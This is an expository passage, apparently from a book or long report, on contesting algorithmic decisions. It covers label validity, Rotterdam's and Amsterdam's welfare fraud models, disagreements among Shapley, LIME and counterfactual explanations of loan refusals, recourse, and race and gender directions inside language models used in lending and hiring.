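Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The combined label cut one measure of the bias by more than 80%.

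*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* objects that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost label, since cost reliably measures how much care people use. That is true if the label is meant to measure use, but cost fails at least three of the tests above if the label is meant to measure need. The result therefore depends on what the organization wrote in the "stands for" column, and an organization can pass a test it ought to fail by describing its category modestly after the fact. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose asking such questions when deciding whether to build a model at all, and documenting the answers, which are much harder to revise later if they are dated.

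### What studies of classification add

Validity tests take a category as given and measure how well it works. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), studied how people stop noticing that someone chose a category once it is part of forms and databases. One of their cases is apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned everyone a race. People could apply for reclassification, and some succeeded, but applicants could argue only that a person belonged in a different group, not that the groups should not exist. An appeal against a risk score can have the same limit. An inventory of categories helps if it also records the alternatives the designers rejected, since this shows that they had a choice.

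In "Making Up People" (1986) and later work, the philosopher Ian Hacking described how people change in response to being classified, which can then change what the classification means. He called this a looping effect. If welfare recipients hear that frequent calls to the office raise their scores, the cautious ones will stop calling. Their files will then contain more uncorrected mistakes, and the model may learn to treat silence as suspicious. A category that passed its tests at launch may fail them two years later, so the inventory should give the date each category was last tested.

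Both accounts concern named categories. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter's *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) considers groups that match no known social group, such as dog owners, "sad teens" or people who scroll at a certain speed. Discrimination law seldom protects these groups. Their members don't know they belong to one, so they cannot leave it or organize against it. Wachter argues that this makes membership resemble a trait a person cannot change. The 1,900 people in Cluster 7 are in this position.

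Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had already proposed a remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European data protection law gives people much more control over the data they provide than over what organizations infer from it. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, for instance, the EU court held that an applicant could have his personal data but had no right of access to the official's legal analysis of it. Under their proposal, an organization drawing a high-risk inference would have to justify three things in advance:

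- why this kind of data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant for this kind of decision
- why the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an inference as unreasonable. Samira's city might justify "frequent mover", but it could not justify Cluster 7, because nobody knows what the city is inferring. The right remains a proposal, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as reasonable.

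### Rotterdam's fraud model

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked them with a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build, and investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. The version that Lighthouse Reports examined had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each applying up to nine tests to a person's data.

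The city had trained the model on past investigations marked "fraud" or "no fraud", a weak target label because "fraud" included unintentional violations. About half the people in the training data had the "fraud" label, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The data also contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was the most influential input, and being young raised a person's score.

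To isolate the effect of one characteristic, the journalists made two copies of the data, set that characteristic to a different value for everyone in each copy, and scored both. People were 2.2 times as likely to score above the high-risk threshold when everyone was recorded as having poor Dutch as when everyone was recorded as having good Dutch. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score above it as a profile of a single Dutch man. The experiment shows how these characteristics affected the scores, but not whether the model was wrong more often about some groups, because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations.

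According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If random checks find a violation in 21 of 100 cases, the model would find one in about 32, and the other 68 people would go through an investigation that found no violation.

Rotterdam's programmers had written a script to check whether the model selected too many people from certain groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city suspended the model in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could bias its results. Rotterdam says its own assessments also found bias it could not remove.

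### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports describes a much more careful design, with 15 features and a model type that lets people see how each one affects the score. The city left out gender and nationality. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

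The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. In an early test, the model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.6% of Dutch applicants. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure Dutch applicants fared worse. If the share of applicants who warrant investigation differs between two groups, no realistic model can equalize every such measure. Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

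The city then retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight and others less according to nationality. In testing, the gap between nationalities nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked for, grew.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half the training cases were "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7%. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance because there were so few applications.

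A more basic problem was that the label "investigation-worthy" recorded earlier officials' judgments, which the city admitted were subjective. Equalizing errors between groups achieves little if the label does not reliably show which decisions were errors.

The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on an outside consultant. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city went back to using caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a bit like no decision".

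Amsterdam had also published a partial inventory in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry gives the model's purpose, its data sources and the steps staff take, but not the threshold. It was last changed in September 2025 and still lists equal treatment and better accuracy than staff as advantages. An inventory that records only what the designers expected can mislead people about a system that failed.

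### Whether some predictions are unjustifiable

After Rotterdam and Amsterdam, one might ask whether better design could ever have been enough. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that a whole class of systems is "presumptively illegitimate". The class consists of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make a decision about her on that basis. They raise seven objections:

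- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving away, in which case tutoring won't help.
- The target label differs from what the decision is really about.
- The people a system assesses differ from those in its training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending that had access to 137.
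- Groups with different underlying rates cannot all have equal error rates.
- Proper contestation takes staff time, which uses up the savings that justified automation.
- People change their behavior to suit the score.

Wang and colleagues looked for each flaw in eight prominent systems and found at least partial evidence every time. Some of this evidence is thin. For a life-insurance model, all seven findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, such as research on similar systems, partly because companies disclose so little. The researchers want developers to be required to answer each objection before deployment, instead of critics having to prove harm afterward, but they don't claim that such systems can never be justified.

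Neither Dutch model fits the definition exactly. Rotterdam's was meant to detect past violations, and Amsterdam's imitated officials' judgments, a practice Wang and colleagues treat separately. But most of the objections still apply to both models, especially the one about labels.

The best reply is that a flawed prediction might still do better than the categories it would replace. Johnson and Zhang's *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* points out that US social services mostly choose whom to help with categories that officials made by hand, such as "veteran" or "below the poverty line". Those categories are crude, interest groups can lobby for their own categories, and agencies rarely test whether the categories direct help to the right people. Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could test their written rules too, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as complex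 models.

Johnson and Zhang's point defeats the case for a blanket ban, but the burden of proof stays with developers. A developer who says that a model beats the existing method can test the two against each other, as Amsterdam did. The comparison should also count how easily people can contest each method. Written categories have an advantage here, because a claimant can read "below the poverty line" and a legislature can debate it. Zezulka and Genin (2025) make the related argument that predictions used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as reasons the public could broadly accept, a requirement that "you resemble Cluster 7" would not meet.

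### Who can contest a category

Samira could win her appeal by proving that her address is current, but "frequent mover" would still count against the next person. To show that the feature is a poor sign of fraud, she would need other people's records and the outcomes of their investigations. Even with that evidence, her reviewer probably wouldn't have the power to change the model.

That argument has to come from someone with access to everyone's data, such as a public auditor, an equality body, a regulator or, as in Idaho, the lawyers in a class action. Journalists can make it too, but Lighthouse Reports needed nearly two years to get Rotterdam's materials, and none of the dozens of other agencies it had approached by then gave it the same access.

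Huang and Grote leave most of the work of justifying a model to experts, who are well placed to judge error rates but less suited to deciding what a category should mean. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, did not need statistics training to object that investigating people this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its comments led the city to drop age and several other inputs. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a right of appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in welfare AI, so this kind of consultation may matter more to them.

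The Participation Council could only advise. In March 2022 it asked Amsterdam to stop the experiment, but the city continued for another 20 months. The elected city council didn't learn of the pilot until the month officials had planned to start it. If either body had been able to demand the validity tests and vote on the results, it could have rejected the category before the city applied it to anyone.

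## Giving reasons when the model's inputs have names

An auditor may be able to challenge a category on everyone's behalf, but a refused applicant usually has to start with the reasons for her own refusal. US lenders must give specific reasons, and when a model's inputs have names, standard software can rank them by their effect on any applicant's result. The top-ranked reasons can all be true but omit the fact that would have reversed the decision.

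### One scorecard, three main reasons

Tomas, an invented applicant, asks a lender for a loan. The lender uses a fitted formula with four inputs:

score = 656 + 2 × income in thousands of dollars − 1.5 × card utilization in percent + 0.2 × months at address − 8 × recent inquiries

Tomas earns $40,000 and has lived at his address for 10 months. His card utilization, the share of his credit limit that he is using, is 70%, and his credit report shows three inquiries, which are recent checks by other lenders. He scores 609, and the lender refuses anyone below 640.

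To decide which input hurt him most, the lender has to compare him with somebody. The average applicant earns $50,000, uses 40% of the limit, has spent 60 months at the same address, has one inquiry and scores 700. Tomas's utilization is 30 percentage points higher, which costs him 1.5 × 30 = 45 points. His four contributions add up to −91, exactly the gap between 700 and 609. Other comparisons give different figures:

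| Tomas compared with | Their score | Income | Utilization | Address | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (50, 40, 60, 1) | 700 | −20 | **−45** | −10 | −16 |
| The average approved applicant (70, 35, 70, 1) | 749.5 | **−60** | −52.5 | −12 | −16 |
| A typical applicant just above the cutoff (42, 62, 40, 1) | 647 | −4 | −12 | −6 | **−16** |

The main reason is utilization in the first row, income in the second and inquiries in the third, although Tomas and the formula are the same in every row. Regulation B's official commentary does not require a particular method. It gives two comparisons as examples, one with all applicants and one with those at or slightly above the passing score, so the lender could defend either the first row or the last.

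Suppose the card company has reported half of Tomas's real credit limit. His true utilization is 35%, his true score is 661.5, and he should get the loan. If the lender gives utilization as its reason, he knows to check that figure, but if it gives only inquiries, he will probably never find the mistake. A letter with two reasons would include utilization under all three comparisons, which is a good argument for giving more than one. But if a model has 40 inputs, the incorrect one may still be left out, because lenders usually list no more than four reasons.

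### Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals

The contributions in the table are Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them to divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate them, a program starts with the comparison applicant and replaces that person's features with Tomas's, one at a time. It does this in every possible order and averages the results:

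contribution of a feature = average over all orders of (score after replacing it − score before replacing it)

The contributions always add up to the difference between the two scores. In Tomas's scorecard, the order doesn't affect the contributions, because a percentage point of utilization lowers the score by the same amount at any income. For complex models, a widely used method called SHAP estimates Shapley values without trying every order.

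When features interact, a notice that lists only the highest-ranked ones can leave out one the applicant needs to check. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a Shapley procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices. In the paper's example, late payments add 3 units to an applicant's risk and inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilization add 4 units, but only when they occur together, so the procedure credits each with 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

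Ranking each factor by what would happen if it alone changed can still leave reasons out of the notice. If a model applies a penalty when either of two problems is present, a person with both would keep the penalty after fixing one, so the notice would list neither.

LIME, the other common method, generates made-up applicants who resemble Tomas, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. On Tomas's scorecard, LIME would recover the points per unit because the scorecard is already linear. On a more complicated model, the weights depend on how similar the made-up applicants are to Tomas. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) adds that LIME treats features as independent, although income and utilization are often correlated in real files.

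A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant whom the model would approve, without using the ranking. The model would approve Tomas with 49% utilization, with an income of $55,500, or after 165 months at his address. It would also approve him with no inquiries and 65% utilization. All of these explanations are true, so someone has to choose which ones to give him.

### How often the methods disagree

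*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found similar disagreements on a larger scale. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed less on text and on tables of data, such as credit files, than on images, where they ranked the parts in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME, but someone still has to choose SHAP's comparison group.

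Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison group matters in simulated credit-bureau data. In each of five runs, they explained the refusals of 400 applicants by comparing each one with people who had narrowly passed, using first a broad sample and then those with the most similar records. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so the comparison group mattered far more than the model's errors.

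One applicant in the simulation had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. The broad sample also used 53% on average, so the overdue account was the first reason given. The more similar people had all paid late at some point but used only 27%, so the first reason became the applicant's card debt. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

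Tests of how faithfully an explanation reflects the model can also disagree, so an auditor may not be able to use them to find the right explanation. Shanklin and colleagues compare three such tests. The first checks whether the listed features alone are enough to produce the result, the second whether removing them changes it, and the third whether the contributions predict how the score moves when the inputs change. For any two of these tests, there is a case where they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

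Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice must depend on the purpose of the explanation. For a credit refusal, they favor a comparison close to the standard for approval, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short of it. This is generally sensible, but for Tomas it ranks inquiries first, the only factor that could not get him approved by itself.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

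All this assumes an honest lender. SHAP and LIME both test a model on artificial applicants, many of whom combine features in ways that real people do not. A dishonest developer can build a system that recognizes these artificial applicants and scores them with a harmless formula, but scores real people with a discriminatory one. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments on predictions of income and reoffending in which both methods gave fair-looking reasons for models that discriminated. The deception reduced the models' accuracy very little. Another attack manipulates LIME's choice of artificial applicants so that auditors and the people affected get different explanations of the same model.

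A lender hardly needs the methods in these researchers' demonstrations when it can choose the most convenient of several true explanations. Huang and Grote discuss this as "explanation hacking", a term from the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Tomas's lender could accurately tell him to stay at his address for another 13 years, which would divert him from the utilization figure. The best protection is for the organization to fix and publish its comparison group, its ranking rule and the number of reasons it gives before it applies them to anyone. An auditor can then rerun a sample of refusals and check that the letters match.

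### True reasons that cannot change the result

Tomas's inquiries did lower his score, but if he waits until all three have dropped off his report, he will gain 24 points, reach 633 and be refused again.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measures how common this is. It defines a feature's responsiveness as the share of possible changes to that feature, with any knock-on effects, that would get the person approved. Tomas's utilization could take 100 other whole-number values from 0% to 100%, and 50 of them would get him approved, so its responsiveness is 0.5. His inquiries have a responsiveness of zero.

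They trained models on three public credit datasets and explained each refusal with the four highest-ranked features. For logistic regression, a standard kind of fitted formula, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Refused applicants who could succeed by changing one feature | LIME explanations with at least one such feature | SHAP explanations with at least one such feature |
|---|---|---|---|
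| FICO home-equity loans | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% |

In the home-equity data, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations therefore listed no feature that would help if changed by itself. The methods account for only part of this failure. Of the refused applicants, 36.8% needed to change at least two features and 22.2% would have been refused whatever they changed, so no list of single features could have helped those 59%. It is fairer to compare the 22.7% who received useful advice under SHAP with the 41.0% who could have. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, raised the 22.7% only to 29.7%.

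Responsiveness measures recourse, so a feature such as age can score zero and still be grounds for a challenge. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from people who would be refused whatever they changed, and notify developers or regulators instead. Notifying developers or regulators is a good idea, but withholding explanations would deny these people the information they need to dispute the refusal. US law would also still require the lender to give reasons.

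Written rules cause the same trouble when several of them apply at once. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home suitable to live in. Either fact alone bars them. A language model given the rules and the application gave only the assets as the reason, so a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

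Arunkumar V converted seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid, into programs that could check every combination of facts. In six of the seven sets, when two or more separate reasons supported a refusal, resolving only one of them left the refusal in place at least 95% of the time. He then scored 141,750 explanations by 20 language models. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct identified the explanations that would help no better than chance. The strongest commercial models gave useful explanations in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, and asking the weaker models for every applicable rule improved their explanations.

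This matters for challenges as well as for advice. If the family's file overstated their assets and also listed a home that belonged to a relative, they could successfully challenge the asset figure and still be refused because of the home. An agency that relies on written rules should therefore list every ground that would be enough by itself to refuse the application.

### What a clash with common sense proves

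Cheon and colleagues also found a borrower with a monthly income of $4,100 whom a model would approve only if that income fell by at least $581. She would reasonably think this proved the model wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a similar case from the German credit data, in which a model refused a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money made the applicant a safer borrower.

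They asked what such a result proves if common sense is right. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model would make at least one wrong decision within a small distance ε of the applicant's features. A model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate of the chance of repayment is wrong at some point within that distance. They proved three theorems:

1. **Continuity and counterfactuals.** If two nearly identical people should get the same decision, and a counterfactual within ε gets a different one, then the decision is somewhere contestable.
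2. **Monotonicity and LIME.** Suppose more of a feature should never hurt an applicant, but LIME gives it a negative weight. If LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, and its invented applicants all lie within ε and have independent features, the model is somewhere inaccurate.
3. **Reasons and anchors.** An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision, such as "refuse loans longer than 31 months to people with little in their checking account". Suppose a sound rule requires the opposite decision for people with good savings. If enough nearby applicants meet both sets of conditions, the decision is somewhere contestable.

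The first theorem holds because a model that treats two people differently when they should be treated alike must be wrong about one of them. Nothing shows which one, so the bank can answer the borrower in the German example by admitting that it should also have refused the loan of 1,382 marks.

A slightly adapted version of one of the counterexamples that accompany the theorems shows the problem. Let a single feature x run from 0 to 1, let the true probability of repayment equal x, and let the bank's approval threshold be 0.5. The model wrongly estimates 2x for values of x below 0.5. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while an applicant at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. Only the approval is a mistake, although the two applicants are so similar that the difference looks arbitrary. The applicant at 0.20 has a 20% chance of repaying, so the bank's rule correctly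 refuses her.

The second theorem guarantees even less, because an inaccurate estimate may not change any decision. If the model estimates an 80% chance for someone whose true chance is 60%, it still correctly approves her.

Common sense may also be wrong. A lender has a good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, and a very high income can come with unstable self-employment. The German example comes from a deliberately overgrown decision tree that was right 68% of the time, when approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. It illustrates the logic but doesn't show how often a competent lender's model would behave this way.

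Freiesleben and colleagues call a clash of this kind a very weak signal, since most models are wrong somewhere. It does seem too weak to justify reversing a decision, but it seems strong enough to justify a review. A borrower who would have been approved for a larger loan has found a fault very close to her own case, and the bank could check her application with little effort. In Huang and Grote's terms, she should meet the triggering standard but not the overturn standard. To meet the overturn standard, she needs evidence about her own case, such as an error in her file, a relevant fact that the model ignored, or equally accurate models that would approve her.

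### The failures a counterfactual can reveal

The theorems concern the model's accuracy, but a refusal can be unlawful even if the model is accurate. Counterfactuals are much stronger evidence of unlawfulness than of inaccuracy. If an employer's model rejected an applicant but would have accepted him with the same record had he been white, race affected the decision about him, not just one about a similar applicant. Huang and Grote argue that he may rely on that fact even if race was not the main reason and a smaller change would also have got him accepted.

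Someone checking a model for discrimination can easily miss it by changing only one feature at a time. For example, a model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With three yes-or-no features that the law forbids using, there are 7 combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

The counterfactual is often only the first step in contesting a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking a personality test, and his rejection led to a discrimination lawsuit. To build a case, he first needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him show that it was irrelevant, but another applicant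 with the same counterfactual might have had none.

Counterfactuals are less useful when a sound general pattern doesn't fit an individual, as with the vegan whom a hospital's model wrongly flagged for chronic fatigue. Telling him that he would not have been flagged if he ate meat helps only if he knows how diet, iron and his blood condition are related.

Counterfactual explanations are least useful when a record or calculation is wrong. For example, advice about Ines's address hid the mistake in her file. A program that looks for the smallest change that would reverse a decision won't necessarily select the feature affected by the error, so a printout of the four values the lender used would help Tomas more.

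### The case for giving explanations anyway

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, partly to help people contest decisions. In passages that Huang and Grote quote, they argued that counterfactuals identify the key variables behind a decision and could protect people better than the GDPR's drafters had envisioned. An organization can produce these explanations without revealing how its model works, and people without technical training can understand them.

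In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas gave a fuller account of how explanations help. A person compares the model's apparent reasoning with what she knows about the world and notices when it makes no sense. Selbst and Barocas did not think this was enough, because a strange pattern may still be valid, so they also wanted developers to document why they had built the model as they did.

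Most of this defense holds despite the theorems. Someone who sees "card utilization: 70%" can prove that the figure is wrong without knowing how the model behaves on similar inputs. A strange result that proves little about one borrower may be much stronger evidence when hundreds of borrowers report it, because a regulator can then test the model itself. Explanations may also prevent some bad decisions that nobody would have contested. Shanklin and colleagues point out that Congress expected creditors to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, though this works only if the stated reasons are the real ones.

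### Whether explanations help people contest

Most user studies have measured what people think of explanations rather than what they can do with them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people considered a decision fairer if they received clear, individual reasons for it, whether a human or a machine had made it. *Trust in Transparency* (2025) studied how participants perceived a system when they submitted ten mock loan applications and saw different kinds of explanation. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) used written scenarios to study how laypeople judge explanations of loan refusals and medical diagnoses.

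People's preferences among explanations may have little to do with how well those explanations help them challenge a decision. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked participants which of two messages would be more useful to Cora, a 57-year-old whom a bank had refused a loan of $14,318. The first message said that the bank would have refused her even if she had asked for $1,397. The second added that this was because of her age. The paper reports that people prefer explanations with the added reason. That reason would also give Cora grounds to suspect age discrimination, but participants were not asked whether it would help her challenge the refusal.

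Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, objects that most studies treat explanations as an end in themselves and ignore the right to contest. She calls for explanations that also cover why an organization built and adopted the system, which is close to what Selbst and Barocas wanted. Such an explanation would help someone like Samira argue that "frequent mover" is a poor sign of fraud, whereas a list of contributions would show her only how much that input raised her score.

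Perceived fairness can be a misleading goal. If a clear explanation makes a wrong decision seem fair, fewer people may challenge it, and the organization could take the lack of challenges as a sign that its decisions are accurate. A better experiment would give participants a refusal based on a file with a planted error, such as Tomas's halved credit limit. Some would receive ranked reasons, some a counterfactual and some a plain printout of the recorded values. The researchers would count how many people in each group found the error and got the decision reversed. They should also include some correct refusals, to see whether any format encourages people to bring challenges they cannot win.

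## Surfacing categories held in a learned representation

A printout of recorded values would help Tomas because his lender's formula has only four inputs, each with a name. A customer whose bank scores her from raw transactions would get a printout of hundreds of card payments and perhaps a thousand unlabeled numbers. Someone has to find the categories in those numbers before anyone can tell her which one counted against her.

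### Where these models are in use

Lenders have gone furthest in deploying learned representations. Braithwaite and colleagues report that Nubank uses its network in credit decisions for more than 100 million people and rescores all its customers every day. The bank also runs versions for lending, income estimates and a second market. It found it could drop 90% of the hand-built transaction features that the network had made redundant without losing accuracy. Such features, like average spending over a given period, have names that a lender could use in a reason code.

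*CADENCE* (2026) describes similar networks at Featurespace, a fraud-detection company, and at Visa, which trained one on six billion card transactions. But a network trained on payments isn't necessarily used to decide loans.

There is less evidence on language models that read case files. Recruitment platforms already use them to screen job applicants (Karvonen and Marks, 2025, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*). *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) says that lenders do not usually let a language model score credit on its own, because established models do better on tables of figures. But a language model could extract facts from documents and pass them to a conventional scoring model.

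Pasquale and Malgieri's *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* describes software that the US Social Security Administration was using as of 2023. The software searches one field of a disability claim for the names of grave diseases so that staff can speed up those cases. It matches words and uses no learned representation, although the agency has worked for years on more advanced language software.

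Most of the experiments below therefore use language models and invented loan or job applications. Their numbers may not hold for a bank's transaction network.

### Why "dimension 212" is not a reason

Suppose a customer's embedding has 1,024 numbers and the one in position 212 lowered her score the most. "Dimension 212 was too high" would accurately describe the calculation, but that position has no fixed meaning.

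An embedding with two numbers shows why. Suppose the embedding is (2, 1) and the weights are (−1, 1). The score is −2 + 1 = −1, and the first number seems to be the problem. Rotating the axes mixes the two numbers without losing any information. One rotation turns the embedding into (2, −1) and the weights into (0.2, 1.4). The score is 0.4 − 1.4, which is still −1, but now the second number seems to be the problem. Each customer's score is the same in both versions, so neither position is the reason for it.

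Many researchers also think that networks store more concepts than they have numbers, by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of all the numbers. A useful reason would have to name what a direction stands for. Whatever method produces that name, a person who wants to challenge the decision needs to know four things about it:

- Is the category stable, so that it would still appear if engineers retrained the model or reworded its instructions?
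- Did it cause the result?
- Can someone without technical training understand it?
- Could evidence, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter, show that it does not apply to her?

"Dimension 212" could pass only the second test.

### Probes and concept directions

A probe is a small model trained to read a named property from a larger model's representation. If a bank suspects that its network has learned to represent irregular pay, staff can label a few thousand customers as having regular or irregular pay and train a simple formula to separate the two groups using only their embeddings. If the formula works on new customers, the embedding contains the information. The bank can also subtract one group's average embedding from the other's to get a concept direction.

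Daniel, an invented freelance musician, has applied for a loan. His bank calculates his score as

s = w·h + b

where h is his embedding, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. Let v be the direction for irregular pay, scaled to a length of 1. The bank can split his embedding into the part that lies along v and the remainder, r:

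h = (v·h)v + r

s = (w·v)(v·h) + w·r + b

The first term of the score is the contribution of irregular pay. Daniel's embedding points fairly strongly in that direction, with v·h = 1.5, and each unit lowers his score by 0.8 points, so w·v = −0.8. The contribution is −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2. His score is −0.4 and the threshold is 0, so the bank refuses him. Without irregular pay he would have scored −0.4 + 1.2 = +0.8, and the bank would have approved him. If the bank's software has missed the wages that one orchestra pays into his other account, Daniel can prove it and contest the refusal.

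This arithmetic would suit the linear model that Ostroukhov and colleagues tested on Revolut's embeddings, but not Nubank's model, which passes the embedding through another network.

#### When the arithmetic misleads

Even for a linear model, the bank has to decide what "without irregular pay" means. The calculation above set Daniel's value to 0, but perhaps no real customer has that value. If the midpoint between people with regular and irregular pay is 1.2, moving him there adds only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 points, so his score becomes −0.16 and he is still refused. Choosing Tomas's comparison group poses the same difficulty.

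Correlated concepts cause a worse problem. Suppose customers with irregular pay also tend to be young, so that the direction for youth, u, overlaps with v (u·v = 0.6), and the score responds only to youth, with w = −(4/3)u. Then w·v = −(4/3) × 0.6 = −0.8, as before. The bank would attribute the 1.2 points to Daniel's pay, although the score depends only on the direction for youth. US credit law restricts the use of age. The bank could reduce this risk by building the pay direction from pairs of customers of the same age.

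In a non-linear model, w·v has no single value. A network might lower the score for irregular pay only when savings are low, so that each unit along the direction lowers Daniel's score by 0.8 points but doesn't change the score of someone with savings. The bank would have to change the representation inside the network, run the remaining calculations and see how the score changed. This can also fail, because the edited representation may not resemble that of any real person. When Karvonen and Marks set race and gender directions to zero in Google's Gemma 3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

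#### Race and gender directions in lending and hiring

Tripathy and Buckmann gave one of the Gemma 3 models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested they were Black or white. The model approved 27.13% of the Black-named applications and 27.27% of the white-named ones. Only 22 pairs received different decisions.

They then calculated a race direction from the average difference between the paired representations. Adding 40 times that difference in the model's middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals of white-named applicants into refusals. Shifting the representations of refused Black-named applicants in the opposite direction produced few approvals. In another model, Qwen 2.5, the effect was strongest for Black-named applicants instead.

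Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should test a model's internal representations as well as its outputs. This is sensible for a regulator, since a later update could bring a suppressed association back into use. The evidence is much less useful to a refused applicant. The change was 40 times the average gap between the two groups of names, so it shows that the race direction can alter a decision but does not show that it altered hers. Swapping the names is a better test of that, and it made almost no difference.

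In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, the directions did affect the models' decisions. Language models that had treated candidates almost equally became biased when the researchers added realistic details such as an employer's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. The researchers used a separate set of invented scenarios to find race and gender directions, then moved every candidate's representation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1.

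The correction also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as Howard University's or Georgetown's. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college, because the directions came from texts unrelated to these résumés. The correction lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models. In one, they needed a block of 500 of its 2,048 dimensions to capture race. Averaging applicants' values within such blocks reduced that model's bias by 37% to 57%, but the correction could fail if they changed the prompt's layout or stated the applicant's race. An agency could hardly put a category in a notice if redesigning the application form might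 make it disappear.

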